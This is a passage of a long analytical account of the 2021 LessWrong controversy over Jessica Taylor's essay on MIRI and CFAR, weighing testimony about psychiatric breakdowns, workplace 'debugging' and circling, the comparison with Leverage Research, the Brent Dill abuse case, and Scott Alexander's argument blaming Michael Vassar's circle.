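Much of the essay describes Taylor's fears, which nobody else could confirm or deny. In 2017 she had paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would have her killed. She called this a cognitive error and wrote that even then she would have bet strongly against it happening. Her research had been partly about how an ideal agent should respond to threats, and she found herself applying it to an imagined threat with a gun.

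Taylor thought her surroundings made the fear worse. When she told an acquaintance that she might become a whistleblower about MIRI, the acquaintance suggested talking to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking American military documents. The acquaintance may have meant to help, but was comparing a complaint about a small nonprofit to a leak of state secrets. Taylor described suspicion on both sides, with critics fearing retaliation and people close to the leadership fearing blame and exclusion.

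Rumor also contributed. When police arrested LaSota and other protesters at a CFAR event in 2019, Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had called the police and falsely reported a gun. In her essay she attributes the call to administrators of the camp that hosted the event, but says a CFAR executive had previously called the police about the group. The arrests came two years after she left MIRI, so they can help explain why she kept silent afterwards but not why she became ill.

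She also feared that people would call her crazy. She thought that solving the alignment problem would take strange philosophy, but that anyone whose ideas were too strange risked being pushed aside. She saw this happen to her friend Ben Hoffman, whom some people considered crazy for publishing criticism of effective altruism. She had once thought of saying that people might have "auras" in much the same sense as they have charisma, and worried about how others would react. Her account is based partly on what she observed and partly on her prediction of what people would have said.

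The psychologist Jennifer Freyd uses the term "betrayal blindness" for people's tendency to hide from themselves the evidence that an institution has betrayed their trust. Taylor believed this had happened to her, which would explain why she took so long to object. It also makes that part of her account harder to test, because the theory fits equally well whether she complained or was content at MIRI for a while.

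### The breakdowns

Taylor wrote that in 2017, before her psychotic episode that October, she had most of the symptoms on a published list of cult after-effects. The episode came about four months after she left MIRI. She had taken psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once, an attempt she later called "overly ambitious". During the episode she believed she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterward.

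Taylor wrote that her breakdown and the events around it were "influenced by and 'about'" the situations she described "to a significant extent". She did not say that MIRI alone had made her ill, and she claimed less about causes than many readers supposed.

Taylor knew of at least three other people who had entered psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done short-term work with it. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events but was not an employee of either organization, went to jail after a crisis. Taylor also mentioned two deaths among people connected with the breakaway group around LaSota. One reader could not see how CFAR was responsible for what happened among people who had turned against it.

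orthonormal again supported Taylor, this time on the number of cases. orthonormal believed that people in and near MIRI and CFAR had serious mental health problems significantly more often than the general population, and two of the first cases Taylor mentioned sounded familiar. This was an impression, since orthonormal had no count of the people in the circle from which to calculate a rate.

orthonormal also accepted that the organizations had done harm. The actions of MIRI and CFAR had hurt people unintentionally, by "conveying a strange but honestly held worldview without adding adequate safeties". Several of the breakdowns seemed to have scrupulosity in common, meaning a tormenting fear of being morally bad, and orthonormal wanted the leaders to change the incentives that fed it. A lesson on the subject would not be enough.

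This is a substantial concession to the institutional explanation, made by someone defending MIRI against the comparison with Leverage. Soares wrote that the comment matched his recollections, but he did not clearly endorse its judgment about what had caused the breakdowns.

Taylor cautioned readers against looking for culprits. She thought many people, including herself, had contributed to the problems, and that punishing a few of them would discourage others from talking and would not produce justice. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, because she had no reason to think either would have been better for her mind or career. She wanted people to study the conditions that kept producing such groups in the Bay Area, and thought she and her friends had spent too much time on psychology and too little on sociology.

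Many readers still looked for someone to blame. The essay had a score above 200 on LessWrong until Scott Alexander commented that Taylor had left out the influence of Vassar's circle. By December the essay's score had dropped to 61, while Alexander's comment was at 382, according to *Occupational Infohazards*. Yudkowsky and others called the omission large enough to be misleading. Taylor had mentioned Vassar, but only as a collaborator who criticized the leaders' thinking.

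### The comparison with Leverage Research

Taylor claimed that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. She was on MIRI's staff for only the first months of that period. She knew Leverage through Curzi's account and conversations with former members. She did not want to argue about which place had been worse, but her comparison led to that argument, and most commenters who knew both groups thought Leverage had been worse.

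| | Leverage Research | MIRI and CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism by former staff | Curzi described an informal agreement not to speak badly of the group. | A CFAR employee wrote that staff there shared criticism of CFAR much more often than praise. |
| Contact with friends | A commenter's friend could not visit a partner at Leverage when people feared an infection with mental "objects". | A critic of Leverage who also disliked MIRI's secrecy had never heard of anything remotely similar. |
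| Debugging by superiors | It filled much of some members' days. | A colleague of Salamon's guessed that CFAR had at most a tenth as many hours of it. |
| Urgency | Members believed that no other group could save the world. | The same colleague thought that MIRI's story was more urgent, because of AI timelines, and that overall pressure might have been similar. |
| Workload | Curzi described overfilled calendars. | Taylor had no such problem at MIRI. |

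The last two rows show that the comparison did not always go the same way. Taylor thought Leverage had done better on one subject, because its members could talk fairly openly about their fear of implanted mental processes. Around MIRI and CFAR, she wrote, people discussed such things covertly, and others told them they were crazy. She inferred that the people most troubled by these ideas had less support and so became more seriously ill.

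Taylor's inference rests mainly on her own case and on her impression that Leverage had seen no hospitalizations or arrests, which she did not claim to know for certain. Alexander, speaking as a psychiatrist, thought such beliefs should be treated as an emergency and not encouraged. The outsiders who wrote about Leverage had also seen the open discussion lead to friends being kept apart, a harm that Taylor's comparison leaves out.

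Aella, who was a close friend of Curzi's and dating someone named in Taylor's essay, thought the comparison matched surface features and missed what had made Leverage harmful. Curzi had complained that people at Leverage treated a psychotic episode as an achievement, and Taylor had answered that she too had had an episode. Aella also disliked how Taylor handled the story that a Leverage supervisor had ranked Anders above Kant. Taylor could not remember anyone saying this of Yudkowsky, but guessed that many would have. She added that she did not think people at MIRI had read much Kant. Aella granted that her reading might be uncharitable, but felt that the essay kept suggesting something terrible in words that were reasonable when examined.

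Another reader estimated that specific accusations made up 5 to 10 percent of the text. To this reader, the rest often seemed to follow a pattern in which Leverage had done something, CFAR had not, and Taylor had felt terrible anyway. That criticism is too harsh on the claims about secrecy and persuasion, which orthonormal partly confirmed, but it is fairer for the passages where Taylor starts from one of Curzi's points and offers only a loose parallel.

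Shared features are weak evidence of shared harm. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, written anonymously by someone who had become friends with a few members between 2016 and 2018, compares Leverage with a checklist of cult characteristics but concedes that there are often good reasons to organize a group in some of these ways. Leverage also changed over time. One former member remembered people complaining about having too much freedom, and thought this had changed around 2017.

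The main difference for orthonormal was intention. As orthonormal read Curzi's account, leaders at Leverage had deliberately used members' fragile mental states to keep them from leaving, while people at MIRI and CFAR burned out and left, which helped nobody. The unintentional harm might even have been greater in total, orthonormal added, but intention mattered more for deciding whether an organization could reform. An outside researcher who received funding from MIRI also found much more evidence of bad faith in Curzi's account than in Taylor's. Neither orthonormal nor the researcher described having seen the events at Leverage.

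Salamon first wrote that Taylor's essay spoke for her, and colleagues protested that this would mislead people about how bad CFAR had been. She replied with a thought experiment in which an ordinary American, or an ordinary LessWrong reader, watches the life of a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019, and then that of a random MIRI or CFAR employee. She guessed that the observer would be at least ten times more horrified by the life of the Leverage member.

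She had chosen the period she had heard was Leverage's worst, and she was relying on former members' accounts. Her guess was also about how the two lives would look to an observer. As for the damage itself, she thought that both CFAR and the average workplace did more than a tenth as much harm to people's basic capacities as Leverage had done in those years, mostly in ways that nobody noticed. A commenter doubted that someone who had spent over ten years mainly among people close to CFAR could know much about average workplaces.

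One of the colleagues who had protested called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse", then withdrew the phrase because it sounded rigorous but didn't specify a quantity. He settled on "substantially worse", which is about as precise as the testimony allows.

Taylor's essay also competed with Curzi's for attention. A person with many friends at CFAR and some past contact with Leverage was upset that it had drawn attention away from Curzi's, noting that it soon had more than three times as many comments. People near Leverage said its former members found it hard to speak. One had lost a friend by breaking a promise of privacy in order to ask an outsider whether what was going on there was normal.

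A commenter who reported experiences similar to Taylor's saw a bias in the opposite direction. More people depended on the reputation of MIRI and CFAR than on Leverage's, and a few closely connected groups controlled most of the funding for unconventional work on existential risk. Someone who took that risk very seriously might therefore keep quiet for fear of losing any chance to work on it.

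## What former and current staff said about CFAR

Taylor never worked for CFAR. She went to its events and knew people on its staff, but much of what she wrote about how it worked internally was hearsay or inference. Soon after she published her essay, a commenter using the name PhoenixFriend posted a long list of complaints that seemed to come from inside the organization, and Taylor edited the essay to direct readers to the list. Several current and former employees replied, and Salamon answered most of the complaints one by one.

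PhoenixFriend claimed to be a CFAR employee staying anonymous to avoid retribution. CFAR had very few employees left by then, so some readers assumed PhoenixFriend meant a former employee. Others suspected a former employee of posing as a current one to make the criticism more damning. Someone who had worked at CFAR for most of the previous five years found the list so inaccurate that they doubted a current colleague had written it. Salamon was fairly sure she knew who PhoenixFriend was, and believed the writer was describing real experiences, even where she thought the details or generalizations were wrong.

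Duncan Sabien and Eli Tyre worked at CFAR at the same time, which makes their replies especially useful to compare. Sabien was there full time from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the main workshops for about the last two of those years. Tyre worked there from 2016 to 2020 and was still somewhat involved in 2021. Sabien went through nearly the whole list. Tyre, who answered only the first few points in detail, wrote that the description did not match his experience at all, that several points were "flatly false", and that many others were distortions of something real.

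| PhoenixFriend's claim | Sabien | Tyre | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior staff could hardly refuse debugging. | Not surprised, but his own experience was milder. | False, or at least too general. | Neither felt forced into it. |
| CFAR required staff to take part in circling. | Close to his experience. | General denial only. | No clear agreement. |
| Leaders commonly used psychedelics, and others copied them. | Surprised; he noticed nothing of the kind. | He never heard leaders discuss using them. | Neither saw CFAR encourage drug use. |
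| Staff felt pressure to defer to Salamon. | He felt none, but her interest helped an idea succeed. | Staff often deferred, and at first he did so too much. | Her opinion carried unusual weight. |
| Staff grew apart from family and friends outside. | The opposite of his experience. | General denial only. | Neither recognized it. |
| Leaders practiced "narrative warfare". | Outright false, as far as he could tell. | General denial only. | Neither recognized it. |

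### Debugging and power

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor's own complaint about debugging was that people mostly did it to those they had power over, as Curzi had described at Leverage. She wrote that Salamon did a lot of it. Taylor's friend Ben Hoffman had remarked that every conversation with Salamon turned into Salamon debugging you, and Taylor and others recognized this.

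Taylor thought the practice gave a kind of rank to the more skilled psychologist, who could call someone else "defensive" but would not accept the same remark in return. Ordinary therapy has a similar imbalance, but therapists limit the danger by treating strangers. Taylor had heard that CFAR mixed debugging with conversations about staff conflicts, some of which could end with someone leaving. If this happened, employees who admitted a fear or resentment could not know whether it would be used to help them with a personal problem or to decide a dispute.

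Taylor did not object to the techniques and thought she had learned a lot from observing her own mind. But she remembered the ambitions attached to them as enormous. In 2016 or 2017 she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later told her that some people had such a plan, but that CFAR usually accepted people who did not want to change themselves. Taylor added Salamon's reply to the essay.

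PhoenixFriend gave a harsher account, writing that leaders could avoid being debugged but that junior staff found it almost impossible to do so. According to PhoenixFriend, Salamon sometimes described what she did as implanting an "engine of desperation" in people, and this harmed them psychologically, though some did seem to find a deeper motivation.

Tyre's experience was very different. He could easily turn Salamon down, and she stopped when he was tired or a subject was too sensitive. He estimated that they had a deep conversation, or one in which she taught him a mental technique, about once every four months. He had asked for most of these conversations, and had occasionally debugged her. Sabien remembered fewer than five sessions with less senior colleagues in three years, and he had not pushed for any of them. An employee who worked full time from 2014 to 2016 also remembered little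 debugging among staff, and thought that was right because having colleagues debug you seemed "pretty weird and questionable".

Salamon's answer supported PhoenixFriend more than any of these did. She said at least three colleagues had extensive debugging "sort of forced on them", because others clearly expected it in their job or at regular check-ins. They had not clearly complained, but she did not think that made it acceptable. She called the practice predictably harmful and pointed out that ethical guidelines for therapists had long warned against it. She intended to avoid extensive debugging of people by those with direct power over them.

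A CFAR colleague said these cases involved about three staff members, who had suffered much less than Curzi. Salamon replied that this understated how many people were affected and how bad it sometimes was, and that she knew of lasting harm to people other than those three. She also mentioned someone loosely connected to the staff in the early years who had left CFAR for a psychiatric institution. She thought that debugging and CFAR's handling of trial periods had plausibly contributed, and that stress at work definitely had, along with a vulnerability that predated the job. Tyre knew of no past or present staff member who had had a psychotic episode. This is compatible with Salamon's account, since she did not say that this person was psychotic, and Tyre arrived later and may never have heard of the case.

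Salamon was sure she had not spoken of implanting an "engine of desperation". She had talked about getting in touch with one's "quiet desperation", a phrase she associated with a Pink Floyd song, and she meant a feeling that was already there. Tyre also remembered her interest in this and had never heard the phrase "engine of desperation". But Salamon added that she had led many people through "internal double cruxes" about existential risk, an exercise in which a person sets up a conversation between two conflicting parts of their own mind and looks for what would bring them to agree. She wrote that people often reacted strongly as they felt in their gut that everyone might die.

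The exercise is more relevant to the institutional explanation than the disputed phrase is. Someone may believe for years that AI could kill everyone without being very upset by it, and CFAR was teaching people to stop distancing themselves from the belief. This could help them act on it, but it could also frighten them badly. Salamon did not say how CFAR looked after them afterwards.

The dates are evidence against blaming staff debugging for most of the breakdowns Taylor described. Salamon thought staff debugging had been worst in CFAR's early years, when the organization centered more on her, and that Pete Michaud's arrival as executive director in October 2015 had helped considerably. Taylor wrote mainly about 2017 to 2019, and the people she had in mind were mostly not CFAR employees. Salamon warned that she might be wrong about the periods, because people with power easily underestimate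 how bad it is not to have any. She offered to give the email addresses of current and former staff to anyone trustworthy who wanted to survey them anonymously.

### Circling

Circling is a group exercise in which people describe their feelings and reactions to one another as they occur. Salamon said it was meant to bring the unspoken part of a conversation into the open, so that everyone could look at it together. PhoenixFriend wrote that people are supposed to circle as equals, but that at CFAR subordinates had to make themselves emotionally vulnerable to leaders who might not have their interests at heart.

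Sabien largely confirmed this. He remembered a time when the staff trusted one another enough to talk safely about very personal subjects. Then CFAR added several new employees without preparing them, and expected everyone to stay as open as they had been the day before. He refused to attend for several months, until CFAR told him he had to start coming again because it was part of the job. He did not think circling was meant to make people vulnerable, but agreed that it often did.

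His testimony is strong because he had a secure position and defended CFAR on many other points. If the head of the main workshops could not stay out of the circles, a new employee would probably have found it even harder. Salamon endorsed his account and wrote that it was likely to be more accurate than hers.

orthonormal, Taylor's former colleague at MIRI, saw circling as one of several enthusiasms that had swept through CFAR. People arrived with big ideas and nobody stopped them, orthonormal wrote, and some were not emotionally ready for their responsibilities. orthonormal first blamed Salamon's hiring, but another commenter pointed out that Michaud had done most of the hiring in recent years.

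PhoenixFriend thought debugging and circling together made it hard for junior employees to preserve "the privacy and integrity" of their minds. Sabien thought this had "the ring of truth". Salamon guessed that some staff had this difficulty but most did not. She thought CFAR had intruded on people's mental privacy considerably more than a normal workplace does, but had probably done less damage to their integrity than many mainstream employers.

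### Psychedelics

PhoenixFriend wrote that psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders and spread to other staff by imitation, if not outright encouragement. PhoenixFriend made the claim partly in response to people who had defended CFAR by pointing to Vassar's advocacy of drugs.

Most of the staff who replied disagreed. Sabien remembered workshop participants or volunteers bringing up psychedelics several times, and staff immediately discouraging it. Tyre remembered CFAR telling staff not to discuss the subject with participants, and Salamon saying firmly that psychedelics were destabilizing. Salamon and the two executive directors had never told him, even privately, that they had taken any. The employee who worked full time from 2014 to 2016 also recalled that CFAR strongly discouraged the topic at workshops, and had noticed no serious pressure to take drugs.

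Another employee acknowledged that some staff had used psychedelics and had probably mentioned it in private, but wrote that CFAR never promoted them and taught its workshop mentors that psychedelics often harm people. One commenter recalled a person who worked with CFAR staff in 2016 or 2017 saying that CFAR "can't legally recommend that people try LSD, but...". The commenter had forgotten the rest of the sentence. A guest instructor who had been around CFAR in 2014 and 2015 thought PhoenixFriend was right about the drugs, based partly on what they had seen and partly on what others had said at the time.

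CFAR probably had no policy of encouraging drug use, because several employees independently remembered rules against it. Their testimony is weaker evidence about private use. Tyre, for example, didn't drink alcohol and had taken no drugs except nicotine, caffeine and, once, the wakefulness drug modafinil, so colleagues who used psychedelics had little reason to tell him.

### Deference to Salamon

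According to PhoenixFriend, people at CFAR thought so highly of Salamon's critical thinking that they felt strong pressure to give in if she still disagreed after they had told her all they knew about a concern. PhoenixFriend said that when she came to expect AI soon, a "herd" of employees and volunteers adopted her view almost overnight, and that Salamon also pressed team members to act as if AI timelines were short.

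Sabien had seen neither the sudden change nor the pressure, but did not rule them out. He had noticed a less dramatic pattern when people proposed new classes. Ideas that interested Salamon flourished and everyone discussed them, while anyone whose idea bored her could keep working on it alone or try to interest someone else. This annoyed him, but he blamed the way enthusiasm spreads in any group, and he had seen Salamon try hard to stop people from relying on her first reactions. One reader suggested that he and PhoenixFriend might have seen the same thing from different positions, and that because Sabien felt less pressure than most people, colleagues who followed Salamon seemed to him to be choosing freely.

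Salamon agreed that people had deferred to her and that this was a problem. She had not meant to cause it, but thought one of her habits had contributed. In conversation, she would listen carefully to how the other person saw the world, give evidence against some of their assumptions, listen to their revised view, and then repeat the process, without ever sharing her own opinion or reasoning. Eventually the other person would defer to her instead of holding on to opinions she didn't know how to change. She wrote that on some level she had wanted this.

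The method could produce agreement even when Salamon's conclusion was wrong. She repeatedly showed the other person flaws in their view, while her own was never tested the same way. An honest and intelligent employee could come away thinking that she understood the subject much better, when the conversation had shown only that she was good at finding mistakes.

She did not discuss AI timelines separately in that reply. The general deference she admitted makes PhoenixFriend's account of a sudden change plausible but does not confirm that she pressed staff to act on short timelines.

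PhoenixFriend also complained about double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a fact that would change both their minds. CFAR did not require staff to use it, but colleagues treated a junior employee who refused as intellectually dishonest, while they treated a leader who refused as exercising a right. Sabien found this believable, though he thought it no worse than how most people behave. Salamon guessed that such asymmetries had existed and were important. The employee from 2014 to 2016 had the opposite complaint, that CFAR used double crux too little and left major disagreements about strategy unresolved.

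### A special place with its own stories

PhoenixFriend wrote that CFAR saw itself as the only organization really trying to "figure things out", and that staff believed there was nowhere worthwhile to go if they left. Sabien remembered this attitude and had argued against it. One colleague had claimed that the Bay Area rationalists held a startling share of the world's power to get things done, perhaps 1 percent or perhaps 10. Salamon saw some truth in the complaint and thought the attitude had come mostly from her, because she believed MIRI was rare and important.

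The employees who replied mostly denied that this belief had cut them off from other people. Sabien's friendships outside the community had grown during his time at CFAR, and he took the difference as a sign that he and PhoenixFriend had worked there in different periods or moved in different circles. Salamon had felt some distance from others when she began to worry about AI, around 2008, but it did not get worse at CFAR. The employee who worked there from 2014 to 2016 spent most free time with other groups and would have liked the staff to be closer. Taylor, however, wrote that she and others around MIRI had grown distant from old friends and family who did not understand why the work mattered so much.

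PhoenixFriend also described "narrativemancy", in which leaders compared situations at work to myths and fairy tales, gave colleagues roles in the story and used its plot to predict what they would do, usually to control or blame someone. Sabien knew the word from a colleague's talks about how stories shape social life. The talks had mostly puzzled him, and he had never seen anyone use stories in this way. Salamon could think of one extreme conversation and some repeated conflicts that somewhat fitted the description, but she doubted that it had happened much, if at all, when PhoenixFriend was not involved.

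People also disagreed about whether CFAR had taken its methods from Leverage. PhoenixFriend wrote that goal factoring, which CFAR used in debugging, was largely inspired by Geoff Anders's theory of the mind. In goal factoring, a person lists what they hope to gain from a plan and looks for other ways to get each thing. A student who wants to go to medical school for the prestige and the chance to help people might find that each is available elsewhere. Salamon had taught an early version in 2012, before Anders taught at CFAR, and a participant from that year confirmed this. Anders then developed it and taught it at many workshops, probably in 2013 and 2014. But people mainly do goal factoring alone, whereas at Leverage a facilitator could spend more than ten hours, over several sessions, trying to list everything a person valued. CFAR and Leverage did share some history, but that is little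 evidence of whether CFAR's debugging was as harmful as Leverage's.

### Why colleagues remembered different organizations

The accounts could conflict without anyone having lied, because CFAR changed over the years and its staff did not all have the same standing. Tyre objected strongly to PhoenixFriend's phrase "rank-and-file", because CFAR had never had more than 10 or 11 people, and someone who led one project might take orders on the next. But he also mentioned a time when it had an official hierarchy set out in a spreadsheet. Sabien wrote that CFAR had been more equal in some periods than in others. The least equal periods roughly coincided with a lot of circling and intense one-to-one conversations, so the people with the least power may have joined when the practices were most intrusive.

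People in secure positions may also have missed what others felt. PhoenixFriend described social events at which guests could not tell whether they were enjoying a party, interviewing for a job or defending themselves at a trial. Sabien did not recognize this description but found it plausible. CFAR did blur the line between workshops, the parties that followed and more exclusive alumni events, and he said that his own role was fairly secure and that he was socially oblivious. The employee from 2014 to 2016 suggested another reason, which was that Salamon had an exceptionally bad working relationship with one colleague, and someone who mostly saw that relationship might conclude that the whole organization was like it.

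People may also behave differently in front of those they expect to object. When a commenter raised this possibility, Sabien replied that it had happened to him with Brent Dill, a community member whom others accused of abuse in 2018. He thought Dill had used him as a "shield", perhaps unintentionally. Dill behaved badly in front of other people but never grossly so in front of Sabien, and the others did not tell Sabien because they assumed he already knew. A respected employee's statement that he saw nothing wrong is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Sabien reasoned much the same way about himself when he declined to call most of PhoenixFriend's claims impossible.

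Salamon revised her public reply to PhoenixFriend after a CFAR colleague objected to her first draft. The draft stressed what she thought was true in PhoenixFriend's list, because she wanted to welcome someone who was probably finding it hard to speak. The colleague found it misleading and said it would unfairly damage other employees' reputations. Salamon then added more of her disagreements. She still worried that readers who thought well of CFAR would vote down anything that contradicted their view, and she believed that PhoenixFriend had seen real things that many of those readers had not.

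### What Salamon admitted, and what she did not

In the same discussion, Salamon, who had led CFAR, agreed with Taylor that it had been "corrupt". When a board member asked what she meant, she wrote that she had been manipulating the staff with stories about how this or that action would help save the world. She said she told different people different stories, watched how they responded and adjusted the next ones. She had chosen what to tell people "in a way that was more manipulative than I let on". She had also hoarded information to keep more control over people and over how they could affect CFAR's plans.

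She called this systemic corruption and an "abuse of discretion", because she had used people's trust in her judgment to make decisions by a process likely to produce worse results. In her view, others went along because they hoped she was doing something good, because it was easier, and because they all got to feel important. None of them was fully aware of most of it. She thought it had wasted good people's time and money. If she were starting CFAR again in 2012, her first change would be to share information widely among the staff.

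The guest instructor from 2014 and 2015 vaguely remembered seeing, or at least hearing, that Salamon pretended to give people authority and then stepped in when they did not do what she expected. This fits Salamon's own account.

Salamon's admission supports the institutional explanation on deference and control, and it is credible because it damaged her. But it does not show that manipulation caused illness. Salamon described steering her staff toward goals she believed in, which many managers do. She did not link this to Taylor's breakdown, and Taylor had worked for MIRI, where Salamon was on the board but did not run the research.

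She also denied that anyone had embezzled money or that she had said anything she believed to be false. She guessed that reasonable observers who could see everything would place CFAR in the less corrupt half of American nonprofits of its size and age. She thought it had been no worse than typical organizations at sharing information with staff, though she considered that standard too low. She believed that most of the staff, especially in recent years, had suffered little or no harm from debugging.

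Salamon wrote that CFAR had changed by October 2021. It mostly paid people by the hour so that they would not feel obliged to fill their time with vaguely CFAR-like activity. They could also pursue their own projects, and CFAR took more care not to let her or anyone else speak for the rest. One person who attended a recent staff reunion had thought Salamon was avoidant, afraid and too controlling, but came away believing that she was changing and wanted feedback. A commenter was less reassured, arguing that clearing up the old problems would not prevent new ones because the confusion and misplaced trust had built up among people who were already practicing introspection and careful reasoning.

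### A hiring ground for MIRI

One reader doubted that Salamon could agree with Taylor's criticism while leading an organization so close to MIRI. The reader had the impression that CFAR had become "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI." Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an unclear period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. Another reader found it misleading to say this was no longer true, because CFAR had hardly run any public programs since the pandemic began and Taylor's criticism was about the years before.

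A former employee said that from 2015 to 2018, CFAR's programs and curriculum mostly did not serve MIRI, though CFAR ran some programs specifically to find people for MIRI and looked for promising recruits at the others. Toward 2018, according to the employee, some staff started AI Risk for Computer Scientists, the series of joint workshops, which gradually became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them. Salamon wrote that the workshops stopped mainly because MIRI gave up the research it had been recruiting for, and only partly because of the pandemic.

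The reader guessed 60 percent, and Salamon accepted that without explaining how she would measure it. The figure applies best to the years after Taylor left MIRI and had her breakdown.

CFAR used circling at these recruiting workshops, where some participants hoped to get a job, and Salamon had come to regret this. She thought something "pretty powerfully bad" sometimes happened when a person opened up emotionally while also believing they had to please an onlooker with power over them. Applicants could not easily tell whether to be honest about their fears or impress a future employer. She also thought that circling there had had huge benefits, and that it was fine in similar programs that were not directly recruiting people.

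### The complaints against Brent Dill

The complaints against Dill are the clearest case in which CFAR itself had to respond to reported harm. It responded three years before Taylor's essay, and the complaints did not concern psychosis.

Dill had moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014. He attended two CFAR workshops and two alumni reunions, and was a volunteer or contractor at three other events. According to the account CFAR published in 2019, many of its staff sometimes found him manipulative or unethical and kept him out of certain events, but they had no consistent policy. He had told several of them that he eventually wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they mostly took as an unwanted offer of help.

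In 2017 CFAR let Dill assist at a summer program for high school students. He invited one student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the program's director for permission. Other staff stepped in, and the student had by then decided not to go. CFAR reported that the student did not feel harmed. It did not invite Dill to any more youth programs but still allowed him at other events, and later said that not banning him from all its events had been a mistake.

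In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel CFAR had set up the year before to hear complaints and advise on who could attend its events. The panel had three unpaid members, one of them a CFAR employee. In April it recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders, including Salamon, followed its advice. The panel had left the allegations out of its report out of concern for privacy, so the leaders did not learn from it that anyone had accused Dill of abuse. CFAR later conceded that they should still have noticed something was wrong, because the report repeated Dill's descriptions of himself almost word for word and read like a press release for him.

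Three public posts in September 2018 accused Dill of serious abuse and caused an outcry. The panel made things worse by emailing a number of people in the community and naming the person who had complained to it in confidence. The email also presented the panel's narrow decision about access to events as something like a verdict on Dill and all the accusations. Two days later, CFAR apologized, disbanded the panel and banned Dill from all its activities until a better process could review the recommendation. It called the ban a precaution, not a judgment, and took the blame for giving the volunteers too little support and supervision.

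In its fuller 2019 account, CFAR said it now considered it credible that Dill had routinely manipulated people and had abused at least two partners. It knew of no serious harm directly from his dealings with CFAR, but many people had said that they met him at its events or trusted him more because they had seen him there. CFAR blamed itself for thinking too little about safety and for relying on personal judgment where it needed firm procedures. The panel had not studied how to investigate abuse, so it had no policy on when to contact more of an accused person's former partners. CFAR promised to be more careful about invitations and to make it easier for staff to veto them. In *Brent Dill*, the pseudonymous blogger Defender (2026) rejects the public account, but also writes that nobody who knows the full story is willing to tell it openly.

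The case is relevant to both explanations of the later breakdowns. Dill was not on CFAR's staff, so in one sense the danger came from outside. But CFAR had let him help at its events and had followed a recommendation that seemed to clear him, and both made him look trustworthy. An organization with many friends and alumni can add to the harm an outsider does without employing him or intending any harm.

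Readers in 2021 disagreed about how honest CFAR had been. One thought it had revealed as little as it could and said more only under public pressure. The 2019 account's lead author, a CFAR employee, was hurt by this criticism. The lead author and Salamon had spent a lot of time looking for bias in their own thinking, and had shown drafts to friends likely to object to any evasion.

Another reader accepted that the final account was candid but pointed out that it had taken six months. CFAR must have known in September about Dill's work at its events, his friendships with staff and what had happened at the youth program, yet its first statements said little about them. The September apology also denied that the panel had known of the behavior described in the three posts, but the 2019 account says the panel had received most of what was in the first. According to the same reader, a 2019 progress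 report did not mention Dill until the reader complained, and then gained a sentence about reformed policies on hiring, admissions and conduct. The reader did not doubt CFAR's sincerity, but wanted to know exactly what had changed and suggested that someone outside the organization check.

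## The explanation that blamed Michael Vassar's circle

Scott Alexander thought Taylor had left out the main connection between the breakdowns. In a long comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that she belonged, or had once belonged, to a group around Michael Vassar. He thought the group's ideas and drug use explained what had happened better than anything MIRI or CFAR had done. He disliked making the accusation, but thought it was fair for the community to defend itself after Taylor had blamed the whole community. He acknowledged that being a psychiatrist biased him. Alexander revised his view in 2022, but by then his comment had changed the course of the discussion.

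### Alexander's argument

The argument has four main steps:

1. Most of the people who became psychotic between 2017 and 2019, and perhaps all of them, had been involved with Vassar's circle or with LaSota's associates, whom Alexander considered an offshoot of it.
2. Vassar's circle taught that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt, conformist and traumatizing, and that people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it. This involved hard conversations that broke down a person's sense of self and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics.
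3. Distrust and drugs together brought many people close to psychosis and occasionally made someone fully psychotic. Members of the circle mostly took the milder states as a success. They discouraged people with full psychosis from getting treatment, because they thought psychiatrists were especially corrupt.
4. The circle recruited from the friends and colleagues of people at MIRI and CFAR, so the breakdowns clustered around two organizations that had not caused them.

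The last step matters because it accounts for the same facts as the institutional explanation, so Taylor could be right that an unusual number of people near MIRI and CFAR had become ill but wrong about the reason.

Alexander also thought that Vassar, who had once run MIRI's predecessor, resented MIRI and CFAR more than he resented the rest of society, not because he considered them worse but because they had wasted a chance to be better. If Alexander was right, some of the distrust in Taylor's essay came from Vassar. But not all of it did, since her former colleague orthonormal confirmed that MIRI had kept some work secret and that people had repeatedly pressed her to accept short timelines.

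### The evidence Alexander offered

Alexander wrote that he did not have hard evidence for all of these points. He based part of his case on Taylor's essay, in which she wrote that psychosis need not be bad and that, with enough support, it could be a way of exploring new perceptions. She cited R. D. Laing, a Scottish psychiatrist who became famous in the 1960s for treating madness as a possibly meaningful response to an unbearable life. Alexander called Laing a pseudoscientist and said Vassar's circle liked him because Laing saw psychosis as a kind of enlightenment. He thought this attitude was closely connected with how the breakdowns happened.

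The passage shows what Taylor believed in 2021, four years after her episode. People often look for something of value in a terrible experience once it is over, so the passage is weak evidence of what she believed before she became ill, and no evidence that Vassar taught her the belief. But the attitude did exist in the community. In an earlier LessWrong discussion about Vassar, a commenter speculated that psychotic episodes might be an adaptation for escaping situations in which people are stuck. The commenter also thought that dislodging people from such situations was important and that too few people were doing it.

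Alexander also quoted a heavily shortened passage from LaSota's blog. He thought LaSota was describing the same breakdowns as Taylor, but more accurately, because she connected them with Vassar. He noticed that LaSota and Taylor had each tried to form a group opposed to MIRI and CFAR, and that Taylor and members of LaSota's group had then had breakdowns. He did not think this was a coincidence, since Vassar had tried to "jailbreak" both women.

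The parallel has other possible explanations. Someone who already distrusts MIRI is likely to enjoy talking to one of its best-known critics, and Taylor wrote that she had tried to form a new group after attempts to communicate with CFAR failed. LaSota's blog was also a shaky source, because two people she had written about later corrected her claims about them.

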